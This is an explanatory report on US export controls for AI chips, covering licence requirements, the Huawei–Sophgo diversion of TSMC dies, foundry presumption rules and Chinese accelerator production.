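The production test for footnote 4 is much the same as for advanced chips, but there is no performance limit. A BIS table comparing the rules lists the product as "any item". Coverage then depends on the customer. The rule applies if the supplier knows that a footnote 4 company is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. It also applies if the item will go into, or help to develop or produce, something that such a company makes, buys or orders.

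The licence requirement therefore applies to a designer whose Entity List entry carries the footnote, even if its chips fall below the limits of 3A090. A Taiwanese foundry that uses American machines needs a licence to supply that designer with a modest server chip, a power regulator or a test wafer. The designer can get around this by ordering through a company that isn't on the list, as Huawei is thought to have done through Sophgo.

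### Headquarters and ultimate parents

BIS can restrict a company's access to advanced chips without naming the company. Under the headquarters test, in force since November 2023, a Chinese group's subsidiary counts as Chinese even if it is registered, managed and taxed in Malaysia.

The test works well for a subsidiary with one owner but is harder to apply to a joint venture. If a Chinese company and a Malaysian one each own half of a data-centre business, it isn't clear whether the business has one ultimate parent, two or none. Lawyers raised the question in 2023 and BIS hasn't settled it, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The firm notes that the agency's latest guidance refers at one point to "ultimate parent companies" in the plural, which arguably prolongs the debate.

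In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to check their customers for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This includes minority shareholders, so a supplier would be unwise to check only the top company. However, a minority stake doesn't in itself trigger the licence requirement.

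### Was there a gap in 2025 and 2026?

For about a year, companies had reason to wonder whether the headquarters requirement still applied to the most powerful chips, because of where BIS had put it in the regulations. In 2023 the requirement was in section 744.23, which deals with end users, and it covered both tiers of 3A090. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part about the stricter tier into section 742.6, as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

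Someone reading the regulations literally could conclude that the requirement had gone with it. Oddly, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary would then have needed no licence for the best chips on the market, but would still have needed one for chips in the weaker tier, because that part of the requirement had never moved.

An anonymous memo dated 29 May 2026, titled "The floodgates have quietly opened", made this argument and circulated in Washington. Two days later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the headquarters requirement still applied. BIS reasoned that it had declined to enforce only what was new in the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the requirement predated it. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance also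 covered servers and other equipment containing chips in the stricter tier.

Critics thought BIS was closing a gap it had created. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had "created the opening" in May 2025. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, argued that Commerce had partially suspended the controls, and pointed to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are based. It acknowledged that data-centre construction was also booming there, so the orders are weak evidence of evasion.

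Others saw no gap. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reported that lawyers regarded the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction, though Beijing criticised it. The Edge Singapore reported that an Nvidia spokesperson called the loophole a "social media story" and said the company's partners had always acted as though it didn't exist. The same report said that separate controls covered Nvidia's and AMD's sales to Chinese customers anywhere. The loophole argument was therefore about the companies that build Nvidia's and AMD's chips into servers.

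Trump administration officials disagreed among themselves, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg's reporting. The article says the gap lasted 18 months, but May 2025 to May 2026 is only a year.

BIS has the better legal argument. When it relaxed the review of some sales to China in January 2026, it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere, which would have been pointless if those companies needed no licence. But a company deciding whether to ship in, say, September 2025 had only the text and the non-enforcement announcement, and BIS took a year to explain how the two related. The guidance suggests that BIS thought some chips had been shipped without the required licences. It allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using and servicing chips they already had, "until further notice from BIS",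 and told companies where to find the procedure for reporting their own breaches.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips exported. Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters that the number was unclear. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* relayed a claim of hundreds of thousands.

For custom chips, the most important part of the dispute concerned manufacturing. According to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, officials also worried that Chinese companies could have had their own AI chips made at TSMC without a licence. Tom's Hardware reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, complained that the May guidance left unclear whether BIS was enforcing the checks that foundries must make on such orders. The outlet added that TSMC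 had reportedly sold its most advanced capacity through 2028, which would have limited use of this route.

The November 2026 rule settles most of this for the future. It restates the headquarters requirement as current law, repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens the foundry checks. BIS would be unlikely to tighten checks it had abandoned. The rule can't settle what companies were entitled to believe before May 2026, which could still matter if BIS tries to penalise them.

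### The affiliates rule after 9 November 2026

The affiliates rule extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It was due to return on 10 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged its suspension until 10 January 2027.

DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce. China announced a matching move on 9 November, the day the extension took effect. Its commerce ministry suspended its own controls on 16 US entities for another two months, citing the eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Both governments appear to be using these controls as bargaining tools, so the outcome in January may depend more on the talks than on the chips themselves.

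If the suspended rule returns, it will matter most for companies with several owners. Suppose a footnote 4 company owns 30% of a Singaporean chip designer, and an Entity List company without that footnote owns 25%. Their combined 55% would be enough to make the designer subject to the footnote 4 rule for any item. During the suspension, the designer isn't on the Entity List unless BIS names it.

The headquarters test might not cover this designer, which may have no Chinese ultimate parent. That test applies to every Chinese group but only for advanced chips and related items, whereas the affiliates rule would restrict a much wider range of goods for affiliates of listed companies alone. In the Federal Register (2025), BIS estimated that the first year of the affiliates rule's suspension would save companies 245 licence applications. This number is small, but it can't include deals that companies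 would have dropped without applying.

### Engineering help, software and memory

An operator that commissions a chip, instead of buying a finished GPU, first needs months of engineering help, and US rules apply to that help as well.

The main control is on technology, meaning the information needed to develop or produce a controlled item. For a 3A090 chip, this can include circuit designs, layouts and simulation results. An engineer can release controlled technology in a phone call as well as in an email. Published information is exempt, including conference papers, textbooks and designs that anyone can download. So are the results of basic research that a university intends to publish. The research exemption ends if the researchers decide to keep their results proprietary, and operators usually insist on confidentiality for a custom chip.

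US law also restricts what "US persons" may do, even when they handle no American goods. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and US companies, wherever they are. The older restrictions concern weapons of mass destruction, missiles and military intelligence. In October 2022 BIS also restricted support for advanced chip production in China, and in December 2024 it widened these limits, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. The chip-related limits are mainly about factories, so an American who helps a Chinese plant make advanced chips clearly risks breaking them. If an American helps a Chinese firm design a chip that TSMC will make, the control on technology is probably the larger obstacle.

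Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, supply most of the design software for advanced chips. BIS required licences for their sales to China from late May to early July 2025. That period was too short to show whether Chinese designers could manage without the software, since designing an accelerator takes years. BIS imposed the requirement by letter to the companies, so it could bring the requirement back just as quickly.

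BIS's December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, clarified how the controls apply to software keys, the codes that unlock a program. Design software usually runs on keys that expire, so a company that already has the program on its servers still depends on the supplier to renew its keys.

The same rule added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to 3A090 as paragraph 3A090.c. It covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which includes every type of HBM that current accelerators use. Because the foreign direct product rule covers everything in 3A090, it also applies to HBM stacks that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea with American equipment. A Chinese operator could therefore design a chip slow enough to fall outside the processor limits and still be unable to buy the memory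 for it. The remote-access control of November 2026 leaves out HBM, according to Morrison Foerster, which makes sense because a data centre can't rent out memory alone as computing power.

### A Singaporean operator and a US design partner

Take a cloud company based in Singapore, with no Chinese owners, that wants its own accelerator with a TPP of 10,000. It hires a design partner in California, and TSMC will make the chip. Under the rules in force since 19 November 2026, the exchanges would probably work out like this:

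1. The operator sends its architecture files to California. Nothing leaves the United States, so no US licence is needed. Once the files are there, however, US law applies to them, and returning a marked-up copy is an export.
2. The partner sends back product brochures and published papers. These are public, so it doesn't need a licence.
3. The partner sends detailed circuit designs to Singapore for the operator to approve. This is technology for a chip in 3A090.a, and the partner needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the new requirements for Singapore and four other countries include related software and technology. A month earlier the partner could probably have sent the same files without one.
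4. The partner gives part of the layout work to its own engineers in Malaysia. The exemption for companies with a US parent probably applies, subject to reporting. It is less certain for files than for chips, because the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions only semiconductors in its summary of the exemption. It would also be weaker if the Malaysian office sent its work directly to the client.
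5. The partner sends the finished layout to TSMC. Taiwan isn't among the five countries or in the restricted groups, and no Chinese company is involved, so the AI chip rules don't require a licence. TSMC still has to make its own checks before it can ship anything.
6. TSMC sends test results to California, which needs no US licence. If the partner forwards them to Singapore and they reveal how to produce the chip, it is back in the position of step 3.
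7. TSMC ships the chips to Singapore. They pass the tests of the foreign direct product rule, and the shipment needs a licence.

If the operator had bought GPUs, it would have needed a licence only for the delivery. A custom chip also requires permission before there is anything to deliver. The operator could spend a great deal on a design and then be refused the chips. A sensible operator would ask for a licence covering the whole project, or at least find out early how BIS is likely to treat the shipment.

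If the company hired a Taiwanese design partner such as MediaTek, the files would no longer start in the United States, but MediaTek's engineers also use American design software. Their layout could therefore be a foreign direct product, and sending it from Taiwan to Singapore would then also need a licence.

The client's nationality makes a bigger difference. For a French operator with a data centre in France, none of the steps would normally need a licence. If the Singaporean company's ultimate parent were Chinese, the partner would need a licence at step 3 even without the new country requirements. It would also need one at step 5, because the layout would be for a Chinese group's chip. The exemption for US-owned users gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors that want their own chips.

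### Allies and substitutes

Foreign governments and companies have long objected that rules of this kind apply American law to transactions between foreigners. For example, BIS can stop the delivery from Taiwan to Singapore described above even if neither government objects to it. Resistance has already had an effect. BIS gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 amid protests from US partners and allies as well as from industry, according to Morrison Foerster.

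The November 2026 rule is narrower, covering five countries instead of the whole world, but its tone towards governments is harsher. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. A gentler way to get a similar result is for countries to adopt their own controls. BIS notes in the regulations that Japan added advanced chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same in September 2024.

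Critics also argue that the rules give foreign companies a reason to avoid American technology altogether. If a foundry used no machines based on listed US technology, and its customers used no American design software, their chips would not meet the production test and would fall outside US control. Each new restriction strengthens that incentive, and a country that has lost access once will be slow to trust American suppliers again.

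The usual reply is that US tools are too hard to replace. BIS's production test supports this, because either US software or US equipment in the factory is enough to bring a chip under US law. A company would have to replace both the software and every essential US machine in the factory, including the testers. TSMC has little reason to try, since it would risk its manufacturing lead and its largest customers, which are American, would gain nothing.

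China's exchange of rare earth magnets for design software in mid-2025 also suggests that it valued the software, though it might have made the deal for other reasons. Because it had to bargain for the software, China is likely to spend more on developing its own.

The reply is therefore strongest for the next few years and for foundries outside China. The rules already deny Chinese companies much of what they want, so these companies lose little by switching to local tools as those improve. Operators in Singapore or Brazil have hardly any substitutes yet, but they can apply for licences, rent computing power or put their data centres in a country that BIS hasn't singled out.

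## The Huawei–Sophgo case and Chinese custom chips made abroad

US control over chips made abroad works only if the foundry knows whose chip it is making. TSMC apparently did not know this in 2023 and 2024, when it made a large number of dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The dies were found in AI accelerators from Huawei, which TSMC could not legally supply without a US licence.

### From Sophgo's order to Huawei's accelerator

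Huawei designs its own accelerators, the Ascend series, and sells them to other companies in China. Since 2020, any foundry that uses US technology has needed a licence to make chips for Huawei, and TSMC says it has supplied the company with nothing since mid-September of that year. Sophgo, which is related to the bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain, faced no such restriction and was not on the Entity List when it placed its orders. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to BIS that Sophgo ordered the dies as if they were its own products and then diverted them to Huawei.

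The diversion became public after TechInsights, a Canadian firm that dismantles chips to study them, found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B in October 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). That month, TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities that one customer's chip might have gone to a restricted company, and it stopped shipments to Sophgo. Huawei replied that it had "never launched the 910B chip", the Taipei Times (2024) reported. Sophgo denied ever having had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, according to Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*.

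The US government moved to cut off the supply of chips before it had determined who was responsible. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China any chips that were made on a 7-nanometre or newer process and could be used for AI. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List. Later that year TechInsights took apart several samples of the newer Ascend 910C and again found TSMC dies, this time alongside parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

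### How many dies, and what penalty

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably ended up with Huawei (Reuters, carried by Claims Journal, 2025). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at more than 2.9 million. The Center for Strategic and International Studies gave a lower figure of over two million, based on unnamed sources, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). TSMC's annual report gives no number.

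Even the lower figure is large compared with Huawei's output. A 910B needs one of these dies and a 910C needs two. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. If every unit in 2024 was a 910B, the two years required just under two million dies. TSMC's dies could therefore have been enough for nearly all of Huawei's accelerators in both years, although SMIC, China's largest foundry, was also making some of the dies.

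The wafers cost about $500 million, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. That is roughly $170 a die if TSMC made 2.9 million dies. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the unlawful transactions, which would explain why two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more.

BIS doesn't always seek the maximum penalty. In 2023 it settled with Seagate for $300 million over the sale of more than $1.1 billion of disk drives to Huawei. At the same ratio of penalty to sales, TSMC would pay about $140 million.

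Other evidence doesn't support SemiAnalysis's statement that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion". In August 2026 Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential". TSMC says in its annual report for 2025 that it has been cooperating with requests for information since October 2024, and mentions no fine in the case. Commerce would normally begin by sending a proposed charging letter, which gives the company 30 days to respond.

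### What TSMC could and couldn't see

A foundry making a custom chip has to find out about both the chip and the buyer, whereas a GPU seller already knows its own chip. Sophgo would have sent TSMC a layout file, a description of the chip and its own name as the customer, none of which would have had to mention Huawei. The House committee describes the exports as unpackaged dies, so TSMC also didn't need to see the finished product. The dies would look like an Ascend accelerator only after they were mounted beside memory and other chips, which a different company could do.

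The foundry could measure the die, but die size alone would not have shown whether the chip needed a licence. The 910C's logic dies are about 665 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI. Under the limits in force since November 2023, a data-centre chip with one die of that size is outside 3A090 if its TPP is below about 2,130, and in the stricter tier if its TPP is about 3,940 or higher. TSMC says in its annual report that foundries may be unable to verify such performance figures independently. Moolenaar said that before BIS introduced the foundry rule in January 2025, customers "could simply lie" about their chips and end users.

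This is a reasonable explanation of how TSMC could have missed Huawei's involvement. It is a weaker defence for making the chip, because TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese. Exporting a chip covered by 3A090 to any company in China required a licence, whether or not Huawei was the final recipient. Heim argued that TSMC should have refused the order because the design was for AI and the risk of diversion was obvious.

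Moolenaar says the exports took place in 2023 and 2024, and the limits changed in November 2023. Before then, 3A090 did not cover a chip with slow enough links to other chips, whatever its arithmetic performance. TSMC could therefore have a better defence for some shipments than for others, depending on what the design files showed about those links.

Some analysts think Huawei still has access to TSMC through other companies. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC has made network switches for Huawei's AI systems and a processor for its servers, and that the processor uses a 5-nanometre process more advanced than the one used for the Ascend dies. They offer less evidence for this than the teardowns provide for the Ascend. Moolenaar reports that TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns, which suggests that TSMC didn't regard Sophgo as an isolated case.

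### Why an Ascend chip stays tainted

A penalty against TSMC would not affect chips that Huawei already had. BIS tried to restrict those chips in May 2025 through General Prohibition 10. The rule forbids buying, selling, financing, storing, transporting, servicing or using an item when you know that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export regulations in connection with it.

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) applies this to any chip that meets the limits of 3A090 and comes from a designer or producer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau. Its reasoning runs as follows:

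1. The designer probably used American software, or the foundry probably used American equipment, so the chip is subject to US law. This is true even if the foundry is in China.
2. The designer probably needed a licence to send its design files to the foundry.
3. The foundry probably needed another licence to deliver the chips.
4. BIS may also have required a licence because a listed company took part. The guidance mentions footnote 4 of the Entity List and footnote 1, an older designation that BIS created for Huawei and its affiliates.
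5. Unless BIS granted these licences, someone broke the law in making the chip, and anyone who knows this and then uses the chip may break it again.

BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples and said the list was not complete. Publishing the list also made it harder for a company to claim it didn't know there was a problem. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the usual licence exceptions for advanced chips don't lift this prohibition, and that it applies to people of any nationality in any country. A Malaysian data centre that installed Ascend servers would be at risk, and the bank that financed them and the contractor that repaired them might be too.

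A user can try to rebut the presumption by asking the supplier to confirm that BIS authorised both the transfer of the design and the delivery of the chip. Crowell & Moring expects this to be difficult. As a concession, BIS will not pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse it, even if the analysis destroys the chip. Without this concession, a teardown like the one that exposed the Sophgo orders could have been a violation.

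The Commerce Department's announcement was at first more categorical than the guidance, stating that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. China complained that this undermined the trade talks the two governments had just held in Geneva. The Japan Times reported that the department then removed the phrase. The revised announcement, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), refers only to "alerting industry to the risks" of using Chinese advanced chips.

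It isn't clear whether the complaint caused the change. On 19 May 2025 a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that the wording had changed but the substance had not, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The ministry was largely right legally, because the guidance still presumes a violation and General Prohibition 10 doesn't depend on how a press release describes it. The softer wording is more accurate, though, since a chip made with the right licences would not involve a violation.

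The guidance applies well beyond Huawei. If a Chinese internet company designed an accelerator classified under 3A090 and had it made without a licence, the same presumption would apply to every server that contained it. A company that buys a smuggled GPU can at least argue that the manufacturer originally sold it lawfully, but with a custom chip the suspected violation usually occurred before the chip existed.

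### ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu

Chinese operators want their own accelerators for the same reasons Google and Amazon do, and also because they can't count on buying Nvidia's. Ordering one from a foreign foundry is lawful if the chip is slow enough to stay outside 3A090 or if BIS grants a licence.

ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, has made the most ambitious reported attempt to have a custom chip made abroad. In June 2024 Reuters reported that it was working with Broadcom on a 5-nanometre accelerator for TSMC to manufacture, and that the companies intended the chip to comply with US rules. They had not yet sent TSMC a finished design. In February 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance was in talks with Samsung about making an inference chip, and that it hoped to have samples by the end of March and at least 100,000 chips during the year, rising in stages to as many as 350,000. ByteDance called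 the information about its chip project inaccurate but did not say which part was wrong.

The rules tightly limit the performance of such a chip. A single-die version must stay under 2,400 TPP to remain outside 3A090, as Nvidia's H20 does, although a 5-nanometre process could deliver far more. ByteDance could add fast memory or tailor the chip to its own models, but a compliant design would waste much of the performance it was paying the foundry for.

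Alibaba and Baidu began earlier, when the rules were looser. TSMC made Alibaba's Hanguang 800, an inference chip announced in 2019, on a 12-nanometre process. Its advertised speed of 825 trillion 8-bit operations per second equals 6,600 TPP, which would put it in the stricter tier today. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a Chinese company was making Alibaba's newer inference chip. The following month, Chinese state television showed a China Unicom data centre with about 16,000 of Alibaba's accelerators, so the chip is no longer used only by Alibaba.

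Samsung began making Baidu's first Kunlun accelerator in a 14-nanometre process in 2020. The chip performs 260 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,080, so 3A090 would cover it unless its die were larger than 650 square millimetres. In April 2025 Baidu said it had switched on a cluster of 30,000 of its third-generation chips, the P800. That November it announced two successors, the M100 for early 2026 and the M300 for early 2027.

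One disputed route around the controls was for a Chinese company to order chips through a subsidiary or front company outside China. *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers*, by Nellis, reports that Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim asked BIS in June 2026 to address this route directly. They argued that the other controls would offer no meaningful protection if Chinese companies could get round them by placing orders at the world's most advanced foundry. In an August letter, Moolenaar attributed the legal doubt about the route to BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. He added that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the foundry rule throughout, and he did not identify any chips that had escaped the controls this way.

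The November 2026 rule has made it harder to manufacture even modest chips abroad. Three days after it took effect, Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, reported that TSMC had paused some deliveries because foundries can no longer rely on customers' performance figures. The pause reportedly affects processes as old as 16 nanometres and threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. An accelerator for ByteDance would face at least as much scrutiny.

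### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won from Nvidia. The market has moved in that direction. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a Bernstein estimate that Nvidia's share of China's AI GPU market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. The research firm TrendForce expected domestic suppliers to take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. More sales fund research, and programmers who have to use Ascend chips will improve the chips' software.

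US controls only partly explain this shift. Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. The Congressional Research Service points out that China adopted a plan to lead the world in semiconductors in 2014, years before the main US controls, and that it restricts foreign firms' market access as its own firms become more capable. China would probably have supported Huawei even without the controls, though perhaps with less urgency and fewer willing customers.

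Supporters of the controls focus on how many chips China can make. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, against 5.9 million AI chips for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output would equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch AI puts the share at no more than 6% even at the extremes of its ranges. These shares are based on peak arithmetic speed, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

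Memory is the main limit. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production as follows:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast a much worse year for Huawei. They expected China to make enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, and thought slower memory would not suit leading models. Their forecast for Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's later estimate, but they were too pessimistic about total output because Huawei still had foreign memory and designed a chip that doesn't need HBM. That chip, the 950PR, is meant for reading prompts, which depends less on memory speed. This supports the critics' claim that Chinese companies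 adapt, but half of Huawei's units are now specialised chips that it might not have built if it could buy HBM freely.

Patel and colleagues also estimated that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM. The estimate is a useful measure of how tight the memory constraint is, but it isn't a forecast of what would have happened without export controls. Without them, Chinese operators could have bought Nvidia's chips or ordered their own from TSMC, and many would have had little reason to buy from Huawei. China would almost certainly have more computing power in 2026, but Huawei might well be selling fewer chips.

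The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because the controls can strengthen China's chip industry while leaving Chinese AI companies short of chips. If the aim is to limit the computing power available in China now, the production figures support the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses this argument against selling Nvidia's H200 to China. It estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than the country could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak arithmetic as an H100, so by that measure three million would be more than three times Huawei's entire output for 2026.

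The same article overstates Nvidia's lead when it claims that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. By Epoch AI's figures, an increase of that size would take Huawei well past Nvidia's current production.

Data centres show a similar gap. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so the gap is more likely due to a shortage of good chips. But a comparison of two sites is weak evidence about a country's total capacity, since Chinese companies could spread theirs over many smaller data centres.

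The critics' case may improve with time. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. After that, Huawei's main problem would be the speed of each chip, because SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years in 2030. The forecast assumes that the controls on chipmaking equipment hold and that China doesn't develop its own machines sooner than expected.

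Much of what looked like rapid Chinese progress in 2024 and 2025 came from dies made in Taiwan, and one intermediary, Sophgo, obtained enough of them for around two years of production. That progress is therefore poor evidence either that the export controls worked or that they had created a self-sufficient Chinese industry. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the last of this stockpile in 2026. Huawei's output now depends mainly on SMIC, which makes the processor dies for the 950PR and 950DT. Those two chips account for about 70% of the units in Epoch AI's estimate for the year.

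SMIC also has other customers. Patel and colleagues argue that SMIC has more capacity for AI accelerators when TSMC makes phone chips for Chinese companies such as Xiaomi. If TSMC's pause in shipments lasts, some of those companies may turn to SMIC and compete with Huawei for the same production lines. By cutting off chips unrelated to AI, the new rule could then temporarily slow Chinese accelerator production and give SMIC more money to expand.

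## The checks foundries must make on chip designers

When Sophgo ordered its dies, TSMC relied largely on Sophgo's description of the chip. Since 31 January 2025, the foundry rule has made a customer's description insufficient by itself, and a foundry or packaging company must assume that an advanced logic chip is a powerful AI chip for data centres until it has one of three kinds of evidence to the contrary. In November 2026 BIS withdrew two of these options for designers in China, Singapore and several other countries, and TSMC and Samsung stopped some deliveries the same week.

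### From a warning sign to a presumption

In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a "red flag", a sign that the order probably needed a licence and that they should investigate. BIS later decided that this test was too weak because it missed chips that have fewer transistors but still exceed the limits of 3A090.

The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore based the new rule on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors in the finished package, which a customer can't easily misstate. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can learn the transistor count from the packaging company. The presumption covers every logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, and every logic chip with non-planar transistors. Foundries have offered such processes for about a decade, so the presumption also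 covers many processors for phones, cars and televisions.

In its original form, the rule took a foundry through these questions:

1. Is this an advanced logic chip? If not, the presumption doesn't apply.
2. Is the designer "approved" or "authorized"? If so, the foundry can rely on the designer's data sheet, or another statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, to show that it is outside 3A090.a.
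3. Will the foundry package the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries? If so, it can attest that the package contains fewer transistors than the limit.
4. Will a packaging company on BIS's approved list do the work? If so, that company can make the same attestation.
5. If none of these routes works, the foundry must treat the chip as a 3A090.a data-centre chip, however slow it really is.

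In January 2025, a chip presumed to be 3A090.a under step 5 needed a licence for every destination, because the AI Diffusion Rule had just imposed that requirement on 3A090.a chips. BIS has since repealed that rule, so a presumed 3A090.a chip now needs a licence only where a real one would, which depends on the destination and on where the companies involved have their headquarters.

Only foundries and packaging companies must make the presumption. A designer that has received its finished chips can classify them by their actual performance when it sells them. The presumption also doesn't cover boards and servers that fall under their own control-list entries, so the rule mainly affects shipments from a foundry to the designer or to a packaging company.

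The presumption is correct for a chip like Google's Ironwood, so no data sheet can overcome it. The designer's status still matters because the foundry rule also narrowed Advanced Compute Manufacturing, the licence exception for production shipments. BIS limited the exception for 3A090.a chips to those from approved or authorized designers, but set no such condition for assembled servers. Under those terms, a server plant in Thailand could receive Google's chips without a licence, but a designer that is neither approved nor authorized would need one to send its chips there.

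### Counting transistors

The limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. BIS set higher limits that take effect in later years for packages without HBM, presumably because ordinary processors gain transistors with each generation.

| Shipment completed in | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
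| 2028 | 30 billion | no higher limit stated |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The gap in 2028 is probably a drafting error, since it would make little sense to raise the limit, lower it for a year and then raise it again. As first published, one paragraph also mistakenly required foundries to presume that packages below the limits were controlled. BIS's explanation makes clear that it meant packages above them.

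A company can quickly estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. This may greatly overstate the true figure, but if the result is below the limit, the company can stop there. In borderline cases, it can instead run standard design-checking software on the layout file. The company must add up the transistors in all the advanced logic dies in the package, so a designer can't lower the total by dividing a chip into chiplets. The designer could still spread the work over several packages on one board.

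The effect of the limit depends heavily on the process. A 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so by the quick method a die of up to about 330 square millimetres passes. Sophgo's dies, at about 665 square millimetres, would have counted as having around 60 billion transistors, so TSMC would have had to presume that they were controlled even if it had known nothing about Huawei. A 16-nanometre process fits only about 30 million. At that density, the largest die that a foundry can normally print would hold some 26 billion, so a package with one such die would always pass.

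A chip's transistor count is only loosely related to how much arithmetic it can do. Google's TPU v4i has about 16 billion transistors, far below the transistor limit, but its TPP of 2,208 is high enough for 3A090. BIS wrote that a chip under the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That assumption is reasonable for training chips but less safe for small inference chips, which many operators commission. Passing the test doesn't change a chip's actual classification, so a foundry that knows a chip exceeds the performance limits can't use the transistor count to avoid a licence.

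### Approved designers, authorized designers and the vetting form

BIS's original list of approved designers, from January 2025, had 33 names. It included operators such as Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Tesla. It also included the design partners Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek, and companies that sell their chips widely, such as Nvidia and AMD. Less obvious entries included Boeing and the payments company Block, which has designed bitcoin-mining chips. The original list did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, or Alchip and Global Unichip, two Taiwanese firms that help operators design custom chips.

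A separate list named 24 approved packaging companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and specialists such as ASE and Amkor. HT Micron of Brazil and KESM of Malaysia are also on the list, though their home countries now face a licence requirement for advanced chips.

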